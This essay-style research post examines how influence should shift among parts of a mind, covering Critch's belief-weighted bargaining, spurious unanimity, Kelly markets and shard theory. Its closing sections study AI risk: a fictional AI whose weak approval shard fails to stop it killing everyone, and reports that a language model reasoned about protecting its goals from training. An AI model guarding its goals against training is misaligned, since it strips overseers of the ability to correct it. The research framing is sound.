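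Some aims depend on forecasts. A part of the mind that favors law school because it expects the work to be interesting can turn out to be wrong, so its forecasting record is relevant. But if one part cares about gardens and another about music, each for its own sake, success at predicting the weather can't show which matters more.

The best argument for letting successful forecasters gain influence starts from what parties with different beliefs would agree to if they had to share one agent. It does not require the forecasters to have better values.

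### Sharing a robot

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) is about how a machine should act on behalf of two parties. In the main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that can give a whole cake to either of them or split it between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the color.

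If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this policy, even though neither of them cares about the color.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another, judged by each party's own beliefs. The weights in Harsanyi's weighted average never change. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that fixed weights fail when beliefs differ, because they can't produce the bet on the cake. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits the cake whatever its color. Outside that range, it always gives the whole cake to the same person. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, it can break ties by color, but the person with less weight still can't expect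 more than 20.

Critch's theorem says which policies are Pareto optimal in general. They are the ones for which some pair of starting weights, w_A and w_B, makes the agent always choose the action with the highest value of

w_A × P_A × E_A + w_B × P_B × E_B.

Here P_A is the probability that Alice's beliefs assigned to everything the agent has observed, given the actions it took. E_A is the value Alice would expect from the action after taking those observations into account. P_B and E_B are the same for Bob. The agent therefore judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and gives more weight to the party whose beliefs predicted the observations better.

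Suppose the starting weights are equal and the cake looks red. Alice's weight is now nine times Bob's, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If half a cake were worth 28 to each of them, the robot would split the cake whichever color it saw, and both would have wanted that in advance. A shift in weight therefore changes what the robot does only if a whole cake is worth enough more than half.

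If the parties have the same beliefs, P_A always equals P_B. The weights then never change, and Harsanyi's rule is correct.

### Why the weights follow Bayes' rule

The proof begins by letting the parties choose between policies at random, for example by tossing a coin. On a graph of Alice's expected value against Bob's, the results they can reach then form a shape without dents. A Pareto optimal policy lies on the outer edge of this shape. For every point on that edge, there are weights that give it the highest possible value of

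w_A × (Alice's expected value) + w_B × (Bob's expected value).

Critch then imagines a single agent that is unsure how a coin has landed. The coin had probability w_A of landing heads, in which case the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is the correct one. If it landed tails, the same is true of Bob. This agent's expected utility equals the weighted sum above, so a policy that is best for the agent is also Pareto optimal for Alice and Bob, and vice versa.

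An agent with one set of beliefs and one utility function should learn from what it sees. By Bayes' rule, its odds that the coin landed heads become w_A × P_A to w_B × P_B. These two products are the weights in the theorem.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. Alice gives each of five independent events a probability of 0.9, Bob gives each 0.5, and all five happen. Each event multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so after five events the ratio is 1.8^5, or about 19 to 1. Alice then has about 95% of the weight, and the agent will gain one unit of utility for her even if Bob loses 18. If none of the events had happened, the ratio would be 3,125 to 1 in Bob's favor, because Alice was so confident.

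Two Kelly bettors with these beliefs and equal starting money would end up with wealth in the same proportions. But Alice and Bob don't use up weight when the agent acts for them, and their records cover everything the agent observes, whereas a trader's wealth also depends on what it spends and which bets it chooses. So the theorem supports letting wealth determine influence only as far as wealth matches these odds. In LIA it often won't match them, because many traders have no probabilities.

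### Two owners on a frozen lake

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives a shorter version of the proof and describes a simple agent built to observe how the weights shift. The agent was tested in a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. The modified version had two goals. The first party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice was slippery, so that 20% of moves would take the agent to the wrong neighboring square. The researchers computed an approximately optimal policy, using 331 sample points to represent how the agent's beliefs could be divided between the two outlooks.

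In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent set off toward goal 2, but by the ninth frame it had seen eight successful moves. The first party had considered each success certain and the second had considered it 80% likely, so the odds had shifted toward the first party by a factor of 1.25^8, or about six. The agent turned and went to goal 1.

In the second run, the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. The first party had given this a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

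Desai and colleagues also examined how the losing party would see its prospects, since a party that expects nothing may stop cooperating. They ran 100 simulations from each position along the agent's path, using the world the loser believed in. In the first run, the second party's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, and then fell sharply. In the second run, the first party knew after a single slip that the agent would never reach its goal.

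These experiments confirm that an agent built to follow the theorem does so. The researchers supplied the goals, the beliefs and the rule for combining them, so the results aren't evidence that a mind would learn to work this way.

### A bet on the facts

Critch and Russell compare the shift in weight to two people betting 100 dollars on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither would base an important decision on the answer, but it matters to whoever is holding the money. The winner gets the 100 dollars because both people agreed to the bet, not because knowing a birth year makes someone more deserving.

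The weights in the theorem likewise depend only on the probabilities each party gave to the observations. If Alice wanted to destroy cakes instead of eating them, she would still have 95% of the weight after the same five events.

Each party accepts the arrangement because it expects its influence to grow. Before the first of the five events, Alice expects her share of the weight to rise from 50% to 59.5% on average, and Bob expects the same of his, though they can't both be right. Someone who thought the event 70% likely, halfway between their two estimates, would expect no change. Critch argues that the parties must nevertheless accept such bets, or they will pass up policies that both prefer.

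Critch also considers treating the imaginary coin as real. The weights would then be beliefs about which utility function is correct, and observations about the world would be evidence about values. But only the coin connects observations to values, and Critch invented it for the proof. The color of a cake has no bearing on whose wishes are right, and many philosophers would call it a mistake to infer what ought to be from what is.

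Many people feel that they have found the answer to a moral question by observing the world. Critch suggests that a mind made of several outlooks might feel this way whenever its weights shifted toward one of them. If that is correct, the feeling is not evidence that the new values are better than the old ones.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

The argument so far relies on both parties wanting the bet. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that such agreement should not count if people reach it for conflicting reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity. In his example, a poor country with old traditions can get a free bridge to a richer, modernizing neighbor. Some of its people dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the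 bridge, but Mongin thinks an organization deciding whether to pay for it shouldn't count this as a reason to build it. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives a starker example, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

The bet on the cake is a case of spurious unanimity. If the true probability of red is p, the bet is worth 30 × p to Alice and 30 × (1 − p) to Bob, so it is worth 15 or less to at least one of them. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Whatever single probability someone assigns to red, they must conclude that the bet leaves at least one of the two worse off than splitting the cake would.

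Mongin argues that somebody who decides for a group needs reasons, which must come from the members' own reasons. If the members prefer the same option for conflicting reasons, their agreement counts neither for nor against it. Such cases are common. Under the standard theory of rational choice, if two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree for opposite reasons.

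Mongin had also proved that a decision maker with one set of probabilities and one utility function usually can't respect every unanimous preference without copying either the probabilities or the utilities of a single member. Critch's agent avoids this problem because it uses Alice's beliefs about the cake to judge what is good for Alice and Bob's to judge what is good for Bob, rather than applying one set of beliefs to both.

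One remedy is to respect unanimity only if people also agree on the probabilities and values behind it. This would remove the case for shifting the weights, because they shift only when beliefs differ. But the remedy may not be enough. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) identifies spurious unanimity as the source of impossibility results for people who are unsure which probabilities to use. It then proves that a related unanimity principle can conflict with respect for people's tastes even if they all consider the same set of probabilities.

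A defender of the theorem can reply that Alice and Bob don't need an outsider's approval. If a designer refuses to build the robot that both of them want, they may buy separate robots instead. Critch studied the problem because he hoped that countries would share a powerful AI system, rather than race to build rival ones, if each found the terms attractive. The reply is convincing for parties that can walk away from the deal, but the parts of a mind can't do that.

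### Comparing notes before betting

Critch's theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, they might prefer to first find out why they disagree.

Mongin gives an example in which pooling information reverses an opinion that everyone shares. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then gives a probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. If both drew white, each thinks that the other probably drew black, so each gives "even" a probability of 10%. But anyone who hears both probabilities can work out that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even. Any weighted average of the two probabilities would still be 10%, and so would the price in a market of Kelly bettors with these beliefs.

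Critch lists this as a limitation of the theorem. If Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't, she may offer him some of her weight in exchange for what he knows. Critch suggests that each party could state how its beliefs would depend on the other's, and a program could then look for a pair of beliefs that fits both statements. Several pairs may fit, and it is unclear how to choose among them.

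If Alice and Bob pooled their evidence and both concluded that red was 50% likely, they would split the cake. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfect reasoners who start from the same probabilities can't knowingly go on disagreeing. If perfect reasoners still disagree after discussion, they must have started from different assumptions, and shifting the weights rewards whoever happened to start with better ones.

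The parts of one mind have more chances to share evidence than two countries do. They often learn from the same experiences, and in LIA every trader has access to all past prices. The case for bets over values is therefore weakest where the parts of a mind communicate well.

### Did the parts of a mind ever agree?

Alice and Bob agree on their robot's policy before they see the cake, but the parts of a mind never made such an agreement. A love of music, for example, may develop years after a person has begun to learn about the world, so it could not have been included in an agreement about bets that were already over.

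The theorem gives no reason to reward forecasts made before the agreement. Suppose a person notices today that one part of their mind predicted the last five events well. If the parts reached an agreement now, the theorem would not determine their starting weights, and the weights would then change only in response to later events. That part could demand a larger starting weight because of its record, but the others would have no reason to grant it.

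One reply is that a market doesn't need a founding agreement, because each trade is a separate bet that both sides choose to make. This reply works only for traders that understand what they are risking, so it doesn't cover a reflex or a trader that is only a rule for buying and selling.

Another reply is that the parts would have agreed to let influence follow success at forecasting. If a mind's policy doesn't fit Critch's formula, some other policy would be better for every part by its own standards, so all of them would have reason to switch. But Critch points out that a policy of serving Alice and ignoring Bob is also Pareto optimal. The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each part should start with, and a part that started with almost none could reasonably reject the deal.

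Defenders can also argue that parties should be free to bet away their influence. A rule against such bets would encourage parties to look for ways around it, and giving influence back to those who had lost it all would leave parties with less reason to bet carefully.

A party with nothing left to gain from an agreement has no reason to keep it. Critch and Russell note that contracts of this kind help only if the parties remain willing to honor them after the bets are settled. The parts of a mind have nothing like the courts people use to enforce contracts. A part that had lost all its votes might still be able to disrupt the others' plans.

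### Keeping a share for the minority

In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) defends a family of decision methods that leave something for the losing side, including Kelly betting and Nash bargaining. Nash bargaining picks the option with the highest product of the parties' gains. These methods tend to maximize a geometric average, which multiplies values instead of adding them. A geometric average is zero if any value is zero, so these methods avoid leaving any party or hypothesis with nothing.

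Garrabrant explains Kelly betting as dividing money among the bettor's possible future selves. If someone with 100 dollars thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, the self who sees heads gets 60 dollars, the self who sees tails gets 40, and each bets its share on its own outcome. At even odds, the self who sees tails ends up with 80 dollars, but would have nothing if all the money had been bet on heads.

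The same approach can protect values. Suppose Alice wants the agent to garden, Bob wants it to play music, and each of them values every additional hour as much as the last. Under Critch's formula, the agent would give Alice all 10 of its free hours after the first of the five events, because her weight would already be larger than Bob's. Under Nash bargaining with the same weights, Alice would get 6.4 hours after the first event and 9.5 after the fifth, leaving Bob with 3.6 and then 0.5.

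This protection lowers the value each party expects in advance. If the cake looks red and the parties bargain in this way with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the robot gives Alice the whole cake with a probability of 70% and otherwise splits it. That is worth 27 to Alice and 6 to Bob, and the values are reversed if the cake looks green. In advance, each of them expects 0.9 × 27 + 0.1 × 6 = 24.9, which is better than always splitting the cake but worse than the 27 they expected from the all-or-nothing bet.

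Garrabrant accepts this drawback because a preference may not extend to what happens in other possible worlds. In one of his examples, two thirds of a person wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. The person might be in any of five kinds of world, and an hour of work does five times as much good in the fifth kind as in the first. If one gaming part bargained for all five worlds, it would accept a deal that gave it all the time in the first two and none in the other three. But games in a world that turns out not to exist do nothing to satisfy a wish to play games here and now. If the gaming part in each world bargains for itself, it gets all the time in the first world, half in the second, and a fifth in the last.

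This makes the objection about consent more precise. Before seeing the cake, Bob has one set of interests, and he gladly takes the bet. If the Bob who later sees a red cake counts as a separate party, he never had anything to gain from the bet.

Critics object that methods of this kind break the independence axiom, a standard axiom of rational choice. It says that if a person prefers one option to another, adding the same chance of some third outcome to both shouldn't reverse the preference. Garrabrant describes a couple who would choose Boston over Atlanta because the husband's preference for Boston is stronger than the wife's for Atlanta. They then learn that he has an 80% chance of getting a job he would love in California. They decide to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get it, since the plan already favors him in most cases.

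The usual warning is that someone could profit by selling such a couple a switch back to Boston once the job falls through. Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't buy it, because they still think the original plan is fair. One critic answered that both would do better if they went to Boston and the husband compensated his wife, but Garrabrant's example assumes they have no efficient way to do this. In a mind that really contained a market, the parts could pay each other, so this defense would be weaker.

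Garrabrant admits that geometric rationality isn't a complete theory. In particular, it doesn't explain where to set each party's zero point, which is what the party gets if there is no deal. *Geometric UDT* proposes an answer for agents that are unsure which hypothesis is correct. It builds on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses a policy from the standpoint it had before observing anything. Each hypothesis's zero point is what it would get if the agent updated on its observations instead. The agent then picks the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over their zero points.

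The discussion of *Geometric UDT* also distinguishes two meanings of a weight on a value. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to rainbows and puppies, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. If the weights describe how much it cares about each, it should make only rainbows. But if they describe its uncertainty about which one it truly values, it has reason to protect both until it finds out. One participant doubted that this difference would remain if what happened in every possible world mattered equally under each hypothesis.

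Better forecasting is no reason to give a forecaster more weight, whether the weights represent how much an agent cares about different things or how likely it thinks different values are to be its true ones. How much an agent cares about rainbows need not change when somebody predicts the weather correctly. An agent that is unsure of its true values needs evidence about those values, and a record of weather forecasts doesn't provide it.

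## Can a value with little wealth avoid being driven out?

One case that comes up in debates about shard theory is a weak value inside a capable agent. Training might give an AI system many aims, only one of which is a slight concern for people. In the market model, this concern would be a trader with very little money. A trader can lose money only on bets it makes, and it needs no forecasting skill to stop betting, so this one could keep its money even if the other traders forecast better.

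### Copying the market price

Suppose the traders in a Kelly market have 100 dollars between them, and the trader that cares about people has 1 dollar. In each round they bet on an event that happens 64% of the time, and a share that pays if it happens costs 64 cents.

In each round, a Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by its probability for the outcome that occurs, divided by the market's probability for that outcome. A trader that starts with a dollar and always uses the market price as its probability therefore still has a dollar after any number of rounds.

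Now suppose the trader insists that the event is only 50% likely. Its wealth falls to 0.5/0.64, or 78%, of its previous level when the event happens, and rises to 0.5/0.36, or 139%, when it doesn't. The average change in the logarithm of its wealth is

0.64 × ln(0.5/0.64) + 0.36 × ln(0.5/0.36) = −0.040,

which is a loss of about 4% a round. Over 100 rounds, the trader's money typically shrinks by a factor of about 53.

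| Trader's betting | Probability it acts on | Typical change per round | Typical share after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the price | 64% | None | 1% |
| Believes 50%, bets a fifth of the Kelly amount | 61.2% | −0.2% | 0.85% |
| Believes 50%, bets the full Kelly amount | 50% | −4% | 0.02% |

Because the price is correct, the stubborn trader's bets are fair and its expected wealth stays at 1 dollar. But that average depends on rare runs of luck that bring huge winnings. The trader has only about a 9% chance of finishing the 100 rounds with more than it started with.

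A trader that copies the price loses nothing even when the price is wrong, though it misses a chance to profit. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that in theory, rational traders who face rational opponents should all copy the price, since it would already reflect whatever any of them knows. But if they all did, nobody would trade, and there would be no price to copy. A trader can therefore rely on copying only while others make their own forecasts.

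A trader that never bets also gives up all influence over the market's beliefs, because it has no effect on prices. Its money is useful only if it can buy something else, such as votes or control of the agent's actions.

Abstaining also works in LIA, because Budgeter never shuts down a copy that places no orders. Trader 7 starts with about 0.8% of all the money. The total starts at 2 dollars and always stays below 3, so trader 7's share stays above 0.5% if it never trades. But LIA only produces prices, so trader 7 would have nothing to spend the money on.

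### How a small share can still shrink

Copying the price protects a trader only against losing money on bets. Each row of the table below starts with the same trader, which has 1 of the 100 dollars, and changes one thing. The trader copies the price in every row except the last.

| What happens in each round | Share after 100 rounds | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Every trader pays 1 cent for computation | 0% | Ngo's model; Qi and colleagues charge a similar rent |
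| The trader spends 1% of its money on its goal, and the others spend nothing | 0.37% | Ngo's model; the economies that Blume and Easley study |
| Rewards increase the other traders' money by 2% | 0.14% | BRIA auction; Ngo's model; the system of Qi and colleagues |
| A newcomer receives 1 dollar of new money | 0.5% | BRIA auction, in much smaller amounts |
| The trader bets as if the event were 50% likely, because its value depends on that belief | 0.02% | Any market where it bets |

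A flat charge for computation takes a larger share of a poor trader's wealth. At one cent per round, a trader that starts with 99 dollars still has 98 after 100 rounds, while a trader that starts with 1 dollar has nothing. Copying a price takes little computation, but a trader that cares about people must also work out when a decision affects them. It might save money by reusing computation that other traders have already paid for. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the theory from a research training program, notes that shards in one network can share the circuits that recognize features of a situation. A concern for people would then need less extra computation in an agent that had to understand people anyway.

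A trader that spends money on a goal loses share only if the others spend a smaller fraction of theirs, as the survival index implies. It could keep its 1% by never spending, but then its value would have no effect. Its best option is to save its money for decisions where a small amount has a large effect.

Rewards to other traders shrink an inactive trader's share of total wealth without reducing its own wealth. In the third row, the trader still has its dollar, but total wealth has grown to about 718 dollars. This can't happen in the Kelly market, where one trader's gain is another's loss. It can happen in the BRIA auction if hypotheses regularly pay less for control than they receive in rewards. Competition limits the effect, because when rivals bid away their profits, their wealth stops growing and the inactive trader's share stops shrinking.

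The effect of newcomers depends on where their money comes from. If each brings a new dollar, the trader's share falls to 0.1% after 900 rounds and keeps falling toward zero. LIA avoids this because its fixed total of 2 dollars already includes the starting money of all future traders. The BRIA auction creates new money for its allowances, but minor traders receive them too.

In the last row, the trader can't copy the price without giving up what it values. The medieval believer in Ngo's essay could not adopt better beliefs about souls and still aim to get a soul into heaven. A concern for people would be similarly vulnerable if it rested on, say, a belief that they are unusually honest, and the evidence contradicted that belief. A concern that didn't depend on what people are like would be safer.

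A trader with perfect beliefs can still lose its share of the wealth if it needs money more in some situations than in others. Suppose it accepts that an event is 64% likely, but the event endangers people, and a dollar does twice as much good when it happens. Like the trader that insured its garden against drought, it buys protection. It stakes 78% of its money on the event and typically loses about 5% a round, more than the trader that insisted on 50%. To keep its share, a trader must give up this insurance as well as any mistaken beliefs.

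### A value that nobody rewards

In a network that learns from rewards, a value has no bets to decline. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, examine how such training changes traits of a language model that the reward does not target. They give each answer a score s for how strongly it shows the trait, and write ω for the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. If the score depends only on the prompt and the answer, then in each step

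the average score changes by the covariance of ω and s.

This is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

Suppose a model shows concern for people in 1% of its answers. If a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 on average, the share rises to 1.1%. If the factor is 0.96, the share falls to 0.96%, about the same proportional loss as the stubborn trader's. The factor works like a trader's probability divided by the market's. A trait with an average factor of 1 keeps its share, like the trader that copies the price. But the factor depends on how training treats those answers and doesn't require a forecast.

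Soubki and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The trait had no effect on the reward, but it became more common when it tended to occur in good responses and less common when it tended to occur in bad ones. If no response showed the trait, how common it was could not change. This offers little protection in practice, because a real language model gives almost any answer some small probability.

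They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint about the answer. They rewarded it only for correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model eventually followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. A weak concern for people could spread or fade in a similar way, depending on whether it tends to appear in the answers that earn rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for working out which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers may soon be able to measure such effects more generally.

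### What a 1% share buys

A trader can keep 1% of the money and still have no effect, depending on how the agent turns money into decisions.

If the agent divides its 10 free hours a week in proportion to wealth, a trader with 1% of the wealth gets six minutes. If the agent decides by majority, with votes weighted by wealth, the trader usually gets nothing. When one rival has 60% of the votes, the trader's vote never changes the result. But if two rivals have 49.5% each, the trader decides every vote on which they disagree, so both have a reason to offer it something for its vote.

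In an auction, the trader's influence depends on how much its rivals want to control each decision. If they bid 50 cents, the trader can win one round by spending 51 cents of its dollar. If its action earns no reward, it has 49 cents left and can't win again at that price. If the rivals bid only 2 cents because they have little at stake, the trader can win 33 rounds at 3 cents each. A weak concern for people could therefore prevail where kindness requires giving up little else, and fail where it requires giving up a lot.

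*Shard Theory* makes an optimistic case that depends on each value getting a proportional share. If training gives an AI system some human values along with many strange ones, the human values could bargain on people's behalf once the system becomes capable. Even if they won only a small fraction of the resources that a civilization could eventually reach in space, *Shard Theory* considers that "quite a lot".

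Critics have answered that a small share could itself be a catastrophe. Suppose the resources could support a trillion good lives. A 1% share would support 10 billion, which is more people than are alive today but 990 billion fewer than there could have been. Both comparisons are accurate, but each side relies on a different one. Critics also worry that a concern for people could be wrong in its details, so that even its share of the resources would go to something people wouldn't want.

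A proportional share also doesn't protect people from the traders who hold the other 99%. If those traders want the land that people live on, spending six minutes a week on kindness won't stop them. The minor trader would need a veto over certain actions, or enough wealth to outbid the others whenever people were in danger.

### How weak values fare as an agent becomes coherent

Shard theorists expect a capable agent to notice conflicts among its values and resolve some of them. *Shard Theory* compares this to a negotiation in which the more sophisticated shards look for a policy that suits all of them. A weak shard may do well if it can take part. If it is only a simple reflex, *Shard Theory* predicts that the planning shards will get around it whenever it conflicts with their goals.

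In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner invents a story about training an AI system to make diamonds. The developers give the system many kinds of task and always reward it near a diamond, so its diamond shard becomes the strongest. It also develops a weak shard for human approval, which grows little because approval rarely leads to the reward. When the system becomes able to examine its own values, its shards settle on a single lasting set of goals, a step Turner calls a values handshake. By then the system has killed everyone. Turner accepts this outcome in the story because the exercise is only about diamonds. A wish for approval is different from a concern for people, but the story still shows how a weak shard could remain in an agent without preventing what it would oppose.

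Timing matters more in this account than in a market, where a trader keeps its money while inactive. The handshake includes the shards active when it happens, and the approval shard is active mainly near people, in situations like those early in training. If no people are around during the handshake, the approval shard may have no influence on the final goals. Critch's belief-weighted bargaining doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't specify the starting weights.

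*contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a reply to Turner, argues that a value's strength is a poor guide to whether it will survive reflection. A person may loudly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, yet only the unease may remain after they think it over. If so, a weak concern for people could outlast stronger impulses, but a strong concern could also disappear.

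In the discussion of that essay, Turner agreed that strength is not enough, but thought it was some evidence. On this view, a shard is most at risk when it directly opposes powerful shards and plays little part in the agent's reflection. Shards that only compete for resources have more room to trade. For instance, an agent that values diamonds and staples might make each from a different kind of comet. This suggests that a concern for people would be safer among aims that only compete for materials than among aims that people's survival would frustrate.

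One commenter was more pessimistic and expected the final goals to come from one or a few shards closely tied to reflection, such as an interest in science or power. The other shards would be like an urge to eat ice cream, which a person plans around without considering it morally important. Another commenter pointed out that training can also reward an agent for how it reflects. If developers rewarded it for reaching conclusions that favored a weak value, that value might become part of its reflection. Their success would depend on whether the agent believed those conclusions or only stated them.

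Participants also disagreed about human reproduction as a precedent. One noted that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, often because technology has made their other wants easier to satisfy. Another replied that very few people in rich countries give up having children for education. In the market, a value can lose much of its share because other goals have become easier to pursue, even if nothing opposes it.

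### Guarding a value against future training

A value can also protect itself by blocking decisions that would weaken it, which is unlike anything a trader does by copying a price. Heroin would strongly reward the behavior that led to it, yet most people never try it. *Shard Theory* explains this by saying that people's existing values lead them to refuse heroin, based on a prediction of what it would do to those values, while the values are still strong enough to block the decision. This requires good forecasts of the agent's own development, rather than of the events a market bets on. A weak value could rely on forecasts made elsewhere in the mind, but it would still need enough influence to block the decision.

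Some language models now reason about how training might change them. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe transcripts they reviewed at Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, without prompting, that training might reinforce its current actions, for example that misbehaving now could make similar behavior more likely later. Højmark and Newman guess that this habit developed from elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during training.

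GLM-5.3 appeared to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could preserve goals the developers did not intend. But *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* finds some evidence in recent incidents that models can also know what an action would cause without letting that knowledge affect their choice.

These reports are therefore only weak evidence for the market model. They show that a model can anticipate how training will affect its behavior, but a system with a single goal could do that too. They don't show whether GLM-5.3 contains separate values that compete, or whether any of them would gain influence by forecasting accurately.
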